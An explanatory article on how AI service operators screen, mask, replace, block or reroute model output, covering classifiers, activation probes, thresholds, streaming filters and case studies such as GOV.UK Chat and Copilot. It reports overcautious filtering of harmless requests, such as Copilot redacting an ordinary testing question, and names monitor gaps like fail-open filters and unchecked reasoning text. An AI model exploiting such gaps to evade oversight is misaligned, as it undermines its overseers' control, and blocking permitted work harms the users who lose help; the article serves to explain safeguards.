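# How AI service operators screen, block and change generated output before users see it

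## What is pre-delivery screening of AI output?

Pre-delivery screening means checking an AI system's output, or the request behind it, before the result reaches the user. "Output" is anything the model generates in reply to a request, whether text, code, images, audio or video. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft all do this screening, as do businesses that build products on their services. The user may receive the model's answer unchanged, an edited version, an answer from a different model, or nothing.

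### One request, from message to answer

Suppose an employee at a manufacturer asks the assistant in the company's business software to summarise a report about a fight on the factory floor. The software vendor powers the assistant with Anthropic's Claude, which it accesses through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running AI models. Infor, a business-software company, offers its customers this kind of arrangement.

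Screening can start before the model generates any text. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes a service that checks the user's message against every policy the customer has set up. If the message fails, the service discards the model's run and returns a message that the customer chose in advance. Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints* includes a sample blocked response, which contains the text "Blocked due to policy violation.", the label VIOLENCE, and a count of zero input and output tokens (the word fragments that models process). The response also lists Claude as the model, although Claude did not write the text.

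The employee's question may be harmless and still fail the check, because the check can cover more than the typed message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for its Fable line of models, explains that the company also screens memory, files, web search results and material from connected apps, so "a block can be triggered by content you didn't type". An operator can also rewrite the request at this stage. Microsoft includes "prompt transformation" among the default safety policies for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud.

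If the message passes, Claude starts writing, and a screen can interrupt the response before it is finished. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who call Claude directly, tells them to treat any partial text as incomplete and discard it.

Bedrock then tests the finished answer. If the answer fails, Bedrock replaces it with the stock message or masks the sensitive parts. Otherwise, it returns the answer to the application "without any modifications". The business that runs the application can then add a final check of its own before the employee sees the answer. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one such check, in which a language model compares each response with a list of what the assistant may do and a list of what it may not, such as disclosing confidential information or claiming abilities it lacks.

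Most of these checks rely on a classifier, a smaller automated system that scores a request or an output for a kind of forbidden content. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) reduces the arrangement to a formula. A model M draws an output y in response to a request x, a guardrail G acts on that output, and the user receives

y′ = G(M(y|x)).

A policy function π then gives 1 if y′ is acceptable and 0 otherwise. The formula keeps the guardrail separate from the model, so a researcher can test either one alone. But it leaves out the check on x, and two values of π are too few to describe what commercial services do.

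### Who does the screening

The operator is the company that runs the AI service, and the model provider is the company that built the model. Anthropic is both when someone uses the Claude app. Microsoft operates Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, but the assistant uses OpenAI's models, which run on Microsoft's own cloud. A smaller business may rent a model through a cloud company, in which case three companies are involved in producing one answer.

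The model's developer, the platform that sells access to it and the business that uses it may each screen its output. When a business buys Claude through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI developers, Anthropic still operates the model, even on Microsoft's hardware, and its safety systems still flag content, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Microsoft advertises a control layer on the same platform that can block responses from Claude agents "before they reach users". The business can also add its own guardrail.

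Users often can't tell which company blocked an answer, though the developer is more likely to be able to. Infor's sample response has one field for the customer's guardrails and another for Bedrock's, and AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists "guardrail_intervened" and "content_filtered" as separate reasons for an answer to stop.

The layers also affect what happens after a block. On Anthropic's own developer service, a customer can ask Anthropic to retry a blocked request on another Claude model. Foundry does not support that option, so a business using Foundry has to build the retry into its own software. If it doesn't, its users get no answer in cases where a user of the Claude app would have got one.

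### What the user may receive

The possible results run roughly from no change to the most change:

1. Delivery as generated: the answer passes every check and arrives untouched.
2. Marking: the answer arrives whole, with information attached. In the "annotate" mode of Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, the service reports what a filter found and removes nothing. For code that matches a public GitHub repository, it adds a link to the repository and its licence.
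3. Redaction: the operator removes or masks part of the answer. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of tags such as {NAME} or {EMAIL} in place of personal details.
4. Replacement: the user gets text that someone wrote beforehand, in place of the model's answer.
5. Fallback: a different, usually less capable, model answers. In Anthropic's apps, most requests that the Fable classifiers flag go to one of the company's Opus models. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label with the name of the model that answered.
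6. Block: a separate system withholds all or the rest of the output. Attempts to extract a Fable model's reasoning end this way, with no fallback.
7. Hidden limitation: the operator makes the model less useful for some kind of request and sends the weaker answer without telling the user.

Redaction, replacement and hidden limitation are all amendments. The operator edits, replaces or steers the output, so the user receives something different from what the model would have delivered.

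Marking is less open than it sounds because the information goes to the developer's software. Microsoft "strongly" recommends that applications display the source of matching code, but users depend on the developer to do it. AWS's equivalent, detect mode, exists mainly so that customers can test a guardrail without affecting anyone.

The difference between replacing an answer and blocking it is small. AWS classifies its stock message as a "Block", but the customer chooses the wording. An employee who sees "Blocked due to policy violation." knows that something stopped the answer, but would probably take "I can't help with that" for the model's own reply.

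Hidden limitation is hard to place on the scale because the answer may look complete. The known example comes from June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted a passage from the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) about requests for help building frontier language models. Anthropic would alter the prompt or the model's internal workings to make answers to these requests less effective, without telling users or switching to another model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested, and Anthropic revised the card, replacing the safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model.

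A false positive occurs when screening acts on a request or output that the operator's own rules allow. A safety margin is content that the operator thinks is probably harmless but blocks anyway, to reduce the amount of harmful content that gets through. The two are easy to confuse, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) counts blocks inside the safety margin as false positives. Comparing error rates between companies therefore requires knowing which definition each one uses.

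### Refusals, removals and account penalties

A refusal is the model itself declining to answer, which it learns to do in training. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, distinguishes training from filtering by when each happens. Developers train a model to behave well before they release it, while input and output filters work when someone asks a question.

Anthropic's documents differ on how to tell a model's own refusal from a classifier's stop in practice, though the distinction is clear enough in theory. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, the model's refusals arrive as ordinary text, and a classifier's stop carries the code "refusal". According to a billing guide for Fable 5, both arrive under that code, and developers have to check a category field to find out which classifier acted.

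Outsiders have less evidence of screening. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) relied on searches for error codes and typical phrases. The Chinese developer DeepSeek often returned an error that read "Content Exists Risk" and labelled the request invalid, although the request was correctly formatted. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) separates error refusals, where no valid answer arrives, from canned refusals, where the same denial appears word for word in several responses. It classes the omission of critical facts separately, as "soft censorship". An omission could result from training, screening or a gap in the model's knowledge, and readers cannot tell which from the text alone.

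Removal after publication applies to material that other people can already see. For example, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* states that the company may disable the sharing of particular content, restrict access to a custom chatbot in its store, or remove forum posts.

The same list includes penalties against an account, from warnings to the loss of access. OpenAI weighs the severity of a violation and any earlier ones before it acts, and a user can appeal. Screening acts on a single answer and doesn't require a finding that the user broke a rule, so the person who asked may have done nothing wrong. The distinction is slightly less clear when users are charged for blocked requests. Anthropic charges developers for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those in its biology category, to make large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards more expensive.

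### Why operators screen

Operators screen output for several reasons and to protect different people. Anthropic stresses misuse in biology, where it believes Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a weapon. Microsoft's default filters cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and the most severe sexual category includes child abuse material. OpenAI names legal requirements as a factor in its enforcement decisions, and points users to separate information on British and Australian online safety laws and a Brazilian statute on children.

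Microsoft checks generated text and code for protected material, which can create copyright liability. Its Customer Copyright Commitment promises to defend customers against copyright claims, but a customer may have to comply with the licence Microsoft cites to keep that protection. A business with an assistant on its website also has to protect its reputation, which is presumably why *Persona Guardrail* treats a false claim about the assistant's abilities as a violation.

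Some rules protect a company and its product at least as much as they protect the public. Anthropic, for example, blocks requests for a model's internal reasoning, which a rival could use to train a copy, and restricts help with competing models under its commercial terms.

Social media companies have many of the same worries, but about content that users post. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 platforms and found that 25 explicitly apply their existing content rules to AI-generated posts, which puts the responsibility on whoever posted. Seventeen of the platforms also had their own AI tools, and 14 of those described controls on what the tools generate or how users share it. The researchers conclude that these platforms regard themselves as "co-producers". LinkedIn and TikTok add another check when the user decides to post the result.

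An AI operator is always in the co-producer's position, because its own system produced the text, and nobody else has seen it. When a screen blocks or changes an answer, the user has no original to compare it with, whereas the author of a post that a platform takes down knows what it said, and other readers may notice that it is missing. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that moderation on AI services had been studied far less than moderation on social media, and saw little sign that companies would share enforcement figures.

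Operators reserve the right in their terms to screen, block or alter output. Cloud companies give some of this control to business customers. Microsoft lets them switch off content filtering for individual deployments of some models. It is also making the harmful-content settings in Copilot Chat adjustable for work such as criminal investigation or legal review, while copyright, biosecurity and image protections stay on for everyone. End users usually have much less control. Anthropic's users can choose whether a flagged request switches to another model or pauses the conversation, but the check runs either way.

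Services also differ in whether they tell users about screening. A notice is a message that screening has acted on an answer, and it lets the user rephrase, complain or go elsewhere. Fable 5's first safeguard on AI development came with no notice. After protests, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff", and the company said it would make the safeguard visible.

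## How does a service check an answer before the user sees it?

A commercial service usually runs several checks on each exchange. Those that need little computing power run on everything, and those that need more run only on the small share that one of the first checks has flagged.

### Word lists and fingerprints

The simplest check compares text with a blocklist of forbidden words or patterns. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a word filter that blocks exact matches. The filter comes with a profanity list, and customers can add their own terms, such as the names of competitors. They can also supply a pattern, such as the layout of their account numbers, to catch text they couldn't list in advance.

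Blocklists are fast, and a business can always find out which entry caused a block. But they don't account for meaning. A list that includes "kill" will stop a question about how to kill a frozen program, and a threat in politer words will get through.

Hash-matching applies the same idea to files. The service computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of an image and compares it with the hashes of images already known to be illegal. This suits uploaded pictures better than newly generated ones, which have no earlier copy and so will rarely match anything. AWS does not include hash-matching among its six Guardrails filters. The nearest equivalent for generated text is a filter for protected material. Microsoft checks answers for known song lyrics, articles, recipes and public source code, which a model can reproduce from its training data.

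### Classifiers on the request and on the answer

A service needs a classifier to catch a politely worded threat. Microsoft runs both the request and the answer through a group of classifiers. Those for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm each assign one of four severity levels, while those for protected material return a yes or no. A general-purpose language model can do the same job by following written rules, as in *Persona Guardrail*.

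A service that blocks a bad request avoids the computation needed to answer it, but it can't always tell from the request what the answer will contain. An answer can be just as hard to judge without seeing the request. "Heat it gently for an hour" could come from a recipe or from instructions for something dangerous.

Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for requests and another that processed answers without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier". It scores the request first. Then, as the model writes, it scores the answer in batches of tokens, each time with the request and the earlier text as context. The new classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model processed the output. Much of the paper is about reducing that compute.

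### Probes and the second check

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that using a comparably capable model to monitor every conversation could double the cost of the service. Their team and one at Anthropic both turned to probes.

A probe is a very small classifier that works on the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

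p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

ψ stands for the activations at the current token, W for the weights and b for a constant. σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The model has already computed ψ to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate language model would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

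Training a probe to work during an answer is hard because the training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to score every token before anyone knows how the conversation ends. If two conversations open with the same innocent paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on that paragraph. Anthropic's researchers gave most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe could score the shared opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

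Probes that Google's team trained on short texts did badly on long ones, where a harmful passage may be a tiny part of the text and an average score can hide it. One of the team's remedies was to use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

In Anthropic's production design, the probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second check by a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that the company trained for this purpose. The system then combines the two raw scores:

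z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The probe's result still counts in the final decision because the two systems tend to make different mistakes, so they do better together than either does alone. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Because so little of what the probe flags is refused, it can raise many false alarms without most users noticing.

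In an earlier version, a small language model did the probe's job, using about a third as much computing power as the second check each time it ran. The small model ran on all traffic and the second check on about 10%, so the small model used (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/10), or about 77%, of the total computing power. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that, and the final system needs 3.5% of the computing power of the original pair of classifiers.

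Google's researchers tested a slightly different arrangement with two thresholds. An exchange passes if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and fails if it is above the upper one, and a larger model decides the cases in between. Sending 8% of cases to the larger model gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the larger model alone, though the error bars were wide. A very high probe score is enough to fail an exchange in this design, whereas Anthropic's design gives every flagged exchange a second check. Google has since added probes for cyber misuse to Gemini, its public model.

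Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's first filter as a fast classifier that checks whether content relates to biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, runs only if it does. An ordinary homework question about cells would presumably always get the second check.

Anthropic has kept the two-step arrangement in its newer models. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a probe runs on every request to Claude Opus 5 and passes anything it flags to a second model, which judges the request and the answer together.

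### From written rules to a trained classifier

All of these classifiers need to learn what their operator forbids. Anthropic starts with a document that it calls a constitution, a collection of rules on what to allow and what to block. (The company uses the same word for the values it trains into Claude, but this is a separate document.)

The clearest public example is the August 2026 change to Fable 5's biology classifier. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the constitution, described harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. The staff then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised constitution. They checked that it still flagged harmful requests and "dual-use" research, which could serve medicine or weapons, while letting more everyday questions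 through.

Developers turn rules into training data by producing examples of both allowed and blocked content. A rule that allows help with lab results, for instance, could become hundreds of questions about blood tests labeled "allowed", alongside virology requests labeled "blocked". Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic examples, which a model generated to fit the constitution.

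After training, the classifier relies on the patterns in those examples and no longer uses the text of the rules. A carefully worded exception therefore has little effect if the training data contains few cases of it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future work could generate examples specifically to teach a classifier where the intended boundary lies.

An operator can skip the training by giving its rules to a general-purpose model as a prompt. It can then change a rule by editing a sentence, and the change applies from the next request. But the operator pays for a full model call for every check. Better wording may not help much. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternative prompts for their language-model monitor and saw no significant improvement.

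Customers of a cloud platform have less control over when a classifier changes. AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters and applies the updates automatically. A business's assistant could start blocking a question it used to answer, even though nobody at the business has changed the settings. AWS recommends that customers keep testing.

### Scores, thresholds and the safety margin

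A classifier produces a score, and the operator must choose the score at which the service acts. OpenAI's moderation tool, for example, returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category. *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, an answer on Microsoft's support forum, warns against treating these numbers as probabilities. A score of 0.8, for instance, doesn't mean that 80% of such texts break the rules.

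Operators therefore set thresholds by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and chose the threshold that would refuse 0.1% of them. With 100,000 conversations, that means ranking them by score and setting the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. For the model that ran before the second check, they instead set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal testing. False alarms mattered less there because the second check would correct them.

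Google's team picked the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms in harmless traffic. The calculation is mechanical once someone has chosen the weights. But no experiment can determine the right weights, because they depend on how bad the operator thinks it is to annoy a programmer compared with helping an attacker.

An operator creates a safety margin by lowering the threshold. Suppose that nearly all harmful requests score above 0.6, but a few score around 0.4. With a threshold of 0.6, the service misses those few. Lowering it to 0.35 catches them, but also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.35 and 0.6.

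Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company gave Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier a wide margin, which means a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering it. The margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic expected it to frustrate users but accepted this so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. A wide margin also helps against people who word requests to get past a filter, because a request that only just gets through is probably harmless anyway.

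The operator can shrink the margin by raising the threshold, but then some harmful requests will get through along with the harmless ones. Retraining the classifier is slower but can give a better result, because if it learns to give harmless requests lower scores, the service can let them through and still block the harmful ones. Anthropic attributes its August update to this kind of improvement, and in its tests the number of biology requests going to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

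### Why streaming makes checking harder

Chat services usually stream their answers so users can start reading while the model is still writing. The operator therefore has to choose between speed and a complete check.

A model that writes 60 tokens a second needs 10 seconds to write a 600-token answer. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a slightly lower speed for Opus 5, 52.8 tokens a second. If the service checks the whole answer at once, the user waits 10 seconds for the first word. If it checks 60 tokens at a time, the first piece is ready after about one second, plus the time for the check, and the rest arrives one piece at a time.

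Now suppose that token 350 begins a passage that the rules forbid.

| How the service checks | First words appear after | What the user has received when the answer stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole answer | about 10 seconds | nothing |
| Pieces of 60 tokens | about 1 second | the first 300 tokens |
| Text first, check afterwards | almost no delay | at least the start of the forbidden passage, and perhaps the whole answer |

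The last row describes what Microsoft and AWS call asynchronous filtering. The service sends text as soon as the model generates it and runs the filter in the background. Microsoft's *Content streaming* promises a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. At roughly four characters per token in English, that is about 250 tokens, or four seconds of generation, and the model in the example would have finished by then.

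Both platforms buffer by default, holding each piece back until it passes. Piece sizes vary a lot. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default of 50 characters for its agents, which is about a fifth of a second of text at the speed above. A 600-token answer would need nearly 50 checks. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, a guide from a company that sells software for managing this kind of traffic, uses 50 tokens as its example, so the same answer would need 12 checks. Smaller pieces let the service stop a bad answer sooner but require more calls to the filter. They also give the filter less context, unless it considers the earlier text as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

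Developers notice the buffering. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the programming toolkit AI SDK, describes text from Azure as slow and arriving "in big chunks". It passes on a fix for the slowness from users, which is to switch to the asynchronous filter. That advice does not mention that end users may then see text before any filter has checked it.

Microsoft has made its asynchronous filter more widely available over time. Zarfati (2023), in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, described it as an upcoming preview. An older Microsoft guide, *Content filtering*, listed it as available only to customers with special approval, whereas *Content streaming* lists it as available to all customers. Microsoft still recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous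 mode for internal developer tools and creative writing assistants.

### Text that appears and then disappears

Asynchronous filtering can let a user read an answer before it disappears. Microsoft explains in its troubleshooting advice that the system is working as designed when forbidden content "appears briefly before being retroactively flagged".

In a sample from Microsoft, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the service begins sending them a word at a time. The protected-material filter then fires, and the stream ends with a code for filtered content and a note of which characters the finding covers, up to character 1,056. By then, the application has already received the lyrics.

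Azure stops the stream, but it can't erase words already on the user's screen. Microsoft strongly recommends that developers write code to remove them or show the user other safety information. If a developer does neither, the lyrics stay there, cut off in the middle. Late detection can also create a legal risk for the business, since Microsoft's promise to defend customers against copyright claims may not cover material that the filter flagged after delivery.

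AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar arrangement on Bedrock, in which the service blocks later pieces of an answer once the filter finds a problem. Bedrock does not support masking in this mode, so a bank that relies on masking to hide customers' personal details has to accept the delay of checking text before users see it.

### Azure and Bedrock compared

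The two platforms offer similar filters, but their settings work differently enough that a business moving from one to the other could easily get them wrong.

| | Azure OpenAI | Bedrock Guardrails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm categories | Hate and fairness, sexual, violence, self-harm | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct |
| What the levels measure | Severity of the content | Confidence that the content is harmful |
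| Default | Blocks medium and high severity | Blocks medium and high confidence, with the console's default settings |
| Strictest setting | Blocks low, medium and high severity | "High" strength, which blocks low, medium and high confidence |
| Languages | Trained and tested on eight | Up to 60 in the Standard tier |
| Streaming | Buffered by default, asynchronous as an option | Buffered by default, asynchronous as an option |

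Azure's filter rates how severe content is, while Bedrock's rates how confident it is that content is harmful. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-severity hate, which Azure's default setting allows. On Bedrock, the same sentence fits the insults category. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that even the weakest active setting blocks anything the classifier marks as harmful with high confidence, so Bedrock would probably block it. Azure's filter might block a vague remark that could be a serious threat because it rates the remark as severe, while Bedrock's might let it through because it has low confidence that the remark is a threat.

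The labels are also confusing. A threshold of "low" is the strictest on Azure, because it catches everything from low severity upwards, while a strength of "low" on Bedrock is the weakest that still blocks anything.

The services in the table also differ in whether filtering is on by default. Azure applies its filters to nearly every model unless the customer changes them. A Bedrock customer first has to create a guardrail. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* explains how to choose a level for each category, with separate settings for requests and answers. Turbot's *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, documentation from a company that sells cloud-management software, gives the console's default level as medium for all five harm categories.

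Neither platform covers everything. Bedrock has no separate category for self-harm, though a customer could define it as a denied topic, which the guardrail should keep out of the conversation. Its filters also skip the model's reasoning text, so an application that displays the reasoning would show users unchecked text. Bedrock can also test whether an answer matches its source documents, though this has more to do with accuracy than harm. Azure's image service checks some rules only against the user's prompt, such as those on public figures and studio characters. It tests the finished picture for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

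Language coverage is another weakness. Microsoft warns that the quality of its harm filters may vary outside English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) lists support for up to 60 languages in its Standard tier, but customers can't tell from this how well the filter works in each language.

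According to Azure's documentation, if the filter is offline or can't finish in time, the service returns the answer unfiltered, with an error message in the accompanying data. Microsoft advises developers to check for that message, which lets them hold back an answer that would otherwise reach users as if it had passed the filter.

### GOV.UK Chat: a public record of one choice

Companies rarely publish the reasoning behind their filters. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the government website GOV.UK, published its reasoning for GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that uses official guidance to answer questions. GDS's *Output guardrails* is a decision record dated 9 July 2024.

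Testers had provoked problematic answers that the team didn't believe it could prevent by rewording the assistant's instructions. It therefore decided to check each answer after the model had written it, and considered three ways of doing so:

- Several calls to a language model, one for each rule. This would be flexible and show which rule an answer had broken, but it would be slower and cost more.
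- One call with all the rules in a single prompt. This would be faster and cheaper, but less transparent, and a complex prompt might fail.
- A model fine-tuned for the job. This promised accuracy, but it would need a large set of examples and retraining.

GDS chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. In tests, this approach had shown good accuracy and used fewer resources than separate calls. The team also chose to show users one general message when an answer fails a check, rather than tell them which rule it broke.

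GDS dropped the fine-tuned model largely because of the deadline for a live pilot. It acknowledged that this left no evidence on whether the model would have worked better, and that it still had to assess accuracy and test whether the order of the rules in the prompt affected the result. The team worried most about false positives, which would make the assistant less useful, and considered missed problems "acceptable in a closed pilot".

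That last judgement is now out of date. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the assistant's official launch in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026, so a bad answer can reach the general public.

GOV.UK Chat still uses the same basic method. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, last updated in April 2026, describes one guardrail for the user's text and another for the answer. Each is a further call to a language model, with rules to check the text against. The output rules cover personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric, among other things. The supplier has changed, and DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the government's technology department, names Anthropic as the provider of the model, which runs on Bedrock.

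Other steps reduce the work left for the guardrails. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a router that sorts each message by type, such as a greeting, before the assistant looks anything up. The model also has instructions to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance.

These steps take time. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* gives an average response time of 10.7 seconds. Most users found that acceptable, but they were happier in tests that simulated faster answers. According to daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*, a summary of a news report, GDS is looking at streaming partial answers while keeping its guardrails. If it did, it could no longer check each complete answer before users started reading.

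Outsiders can inspect GOV.UK Chat's program logic, but not the prompts that contain its rules. GDS's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* explains that the prompts are private partly because they include inflammatory language as examples of what the assistant should avoid.

### Where human reviewers fit

People can't read chat answers before delivery at any real scale. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and its probe flags 5.5% of them, as Anthropic's did. Spending one minute on each flagged exchange would take more than 900 hours for each day's traffic, and users would have to wait for their answers.

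Reviewing the final blocks afterwards is far more manageable. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges would produce 500 blocks, which one person could review in a little over eight hours. That would be too late to help the users whose answers were blocked, but the operator could learn which rules or examples to fix.

Most of the human work therefore happens before or after the conversation. Experts comment on a classifier's rules, and testers look for bad answers before launch. During the GOV.UK Chat pilots, people reviewed more than 1,000 question-and-answer pairs.

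When nobody needs a reply within seconds, a person can check the model's output before the reader sees it. If an AI assistant drafts a letter to a customer, an employee can read it, correct it and decide whether to send it. Automatic filters have already acted on the draft by then, and the employee may not know what they removed.

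## How do operators change an answer instead of blocking it?

A filter that finds a customer's phone number in a drafted letter can remove the number and deliver the rest. Operators can also change an answer in several other ways, some of which are much easier for the reader to notice than others.

### Masking personal data

AWS's developer reference page *GuardrailPiiEntityConfig* lists three actions a business using Bedrock can choose for each type of personal detail: block, anonymise or do nothing.

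Suppose a business chooses to anonymise names, ages and addresses, and its assistant summarises a call to a clinic as "Dr. Anna Reyes saw Tom Hill, who is 40 years old, at 100 Main Street." The reader would see something like "Dr. {NAME} saw {NAME}, who is {AGE} old, at {ADDRESS}." The words "Dr." and "old" remain because AWS doesn't count a title as part of a name and the filter treats only "40 years" as the age.

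An answer with names replaced by tags is still true, but it can be hard to follow. For example, "{NAME} asked {NAME} to call {NAME}" could involve two people or three. An AWS announcement shows numbered tags such as [NAME-1], which would solve this if each person kept the same number throughout.

AWS describes masking as typically useful for summaries of customer service conversations, which don't need the names. Bedrock could originally mask only answers, so a business that wanted to keep personal data out of requests had to block any request that contained it. Bedrock can now mask requests too. A user who asks for a birthday message to Maria could then get one addressed to {NAME}, because the model never received her name.

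Users can usually spot masking, because people don't normally write in curly brackets. But they can't recover what a tag replaced. A developer could hide the change by swapping each tag for a phrase such as "the customer", so the summary reads naturally.

### Replacing the whole answer

In block mode, one phone number in a 600-word answer is enough for the same filter to discard everything and send the stock message.

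Visual Studio Magazine's *Visual Studio Dev Vexed by Copilot's Obtuse Responsible AI Refusal* (2024) reports that Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, redacted its answer to a harmless question. A programmer had asked how "TestInitialize" differs from "ClassInitialize". Both are ordinary labels in Microsoft's software-testing tools. "TestInitialize" marks code that runs before every test, and "ClassInitialize" marks code that runs once before all of them. Copilot replied, "The response is redacted to meet Responsible AI policies", and invited the programmer to send feedback.

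The programmer got none of the answer, although the word "redacted" suggests that part of it survived. The programmer could tell from the message that a filter had acted, but not which rule the question had broken, and asked Microsoft to add a link to an explanation. In a smaller change mentioned in the same discussion, Copilot replaced a link in an answer with a note about privacy.

OpenAI introduced a similar stock message in 2026 for Codex, its coding agent. With some GPT-5.6 models, Codex can pause an answer for an extra safety check and show "This content can't be shown" if the answer fails. OpenAI tells users that the notice doesn't by itself mean they broke a rule. After a series of requests that look risky, the checks can apply to everything an account sends for a while, so unrelated questions may also take longer.

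### Leaving out code that matches public code

Copilot also suggests code as a programmer types, and sometimes a suggestion matches code that someone else has published. Individual subscribers can choose whether to allow or block these matches. People who use Copilot through an employer get the employer's setting.

GitHub compares a code suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of the public repositories on GitHub. If it finds a match or near match and the setting is "Block", it doesn't show the suggestion. If the setting is "Allow", the programmer can see where the matching code came from and which licence applies.

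According to GitHub, the index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and the company refreshes it only every few months. A suggestion can therefore match code that its owner has since deleted, and a copy of code published last week may go undetected.

Businesses have a financial reason to choose "Block". Microsoft's *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code* explains that GitHub takes legal responsibility for copyright claims over Copilot's suggestions only if the customer blocks suggestions that match public code.

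GitHub says matches make up less than 1% of suggestions, so a programmer who sees 200 suggestions a day would typically lose fewer than two. These losses are almost impossible to notice because a missing suggestion looks the same as Copilot having nothing to suggest.

Copilot's chat window was more open, and told users when it had blocked a response for matching public code. Many found the message maddening. In December 2024, Microsoft (2024) presented an alternative for Visual Studio, its programming software. This alternative shows users the matching code, the repositories that contain it and their licences.

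GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) states that the "Block" setting doesn't apply to Copilot's coding agent, which carries out whole programming tasks by itself. The agent keeps the matching code and highlights it in the log of its work. A company that chose "Block" can therefore still receive matching code, and will find out only if someone reads the log.

### Handing the request to another model

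When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it used Claude Opus 4.8 to answer requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or suspected attempts to copy Fable's abilities. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal from Fable. In its early data, this fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Which model answers a flagged question now depends on the subject. If a user asks a Fable model a question that is flagged, it goes to Opus 5 if it is about biology, chemistry or the development of advanced language models, and to the older Opus 4.8 if it is about hacking techniques. Opus 5.5 has its own fallbacks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that flagged biology questions to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5, which answers most such questions itself because it is less capable in the field and so needs lighter safeguards.

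When a flagged question switches a conversation in Claude's apps to Opus, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. The flagged request is still part of the conversation, so it can trigger the same classifier again after the user changes back. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before retrying.

Developers who call Claude directly have to set up fallback themselves, and the resulting answer can contain the work of two models. Suppose Fable has written three paragraphs about network security when a classifier stops it. If the application streams its answers, Opus receives those paragraphs and continues from there. If the application doesn't stream, Anthropic drops the paragraphs and Opus starts from the beginning.

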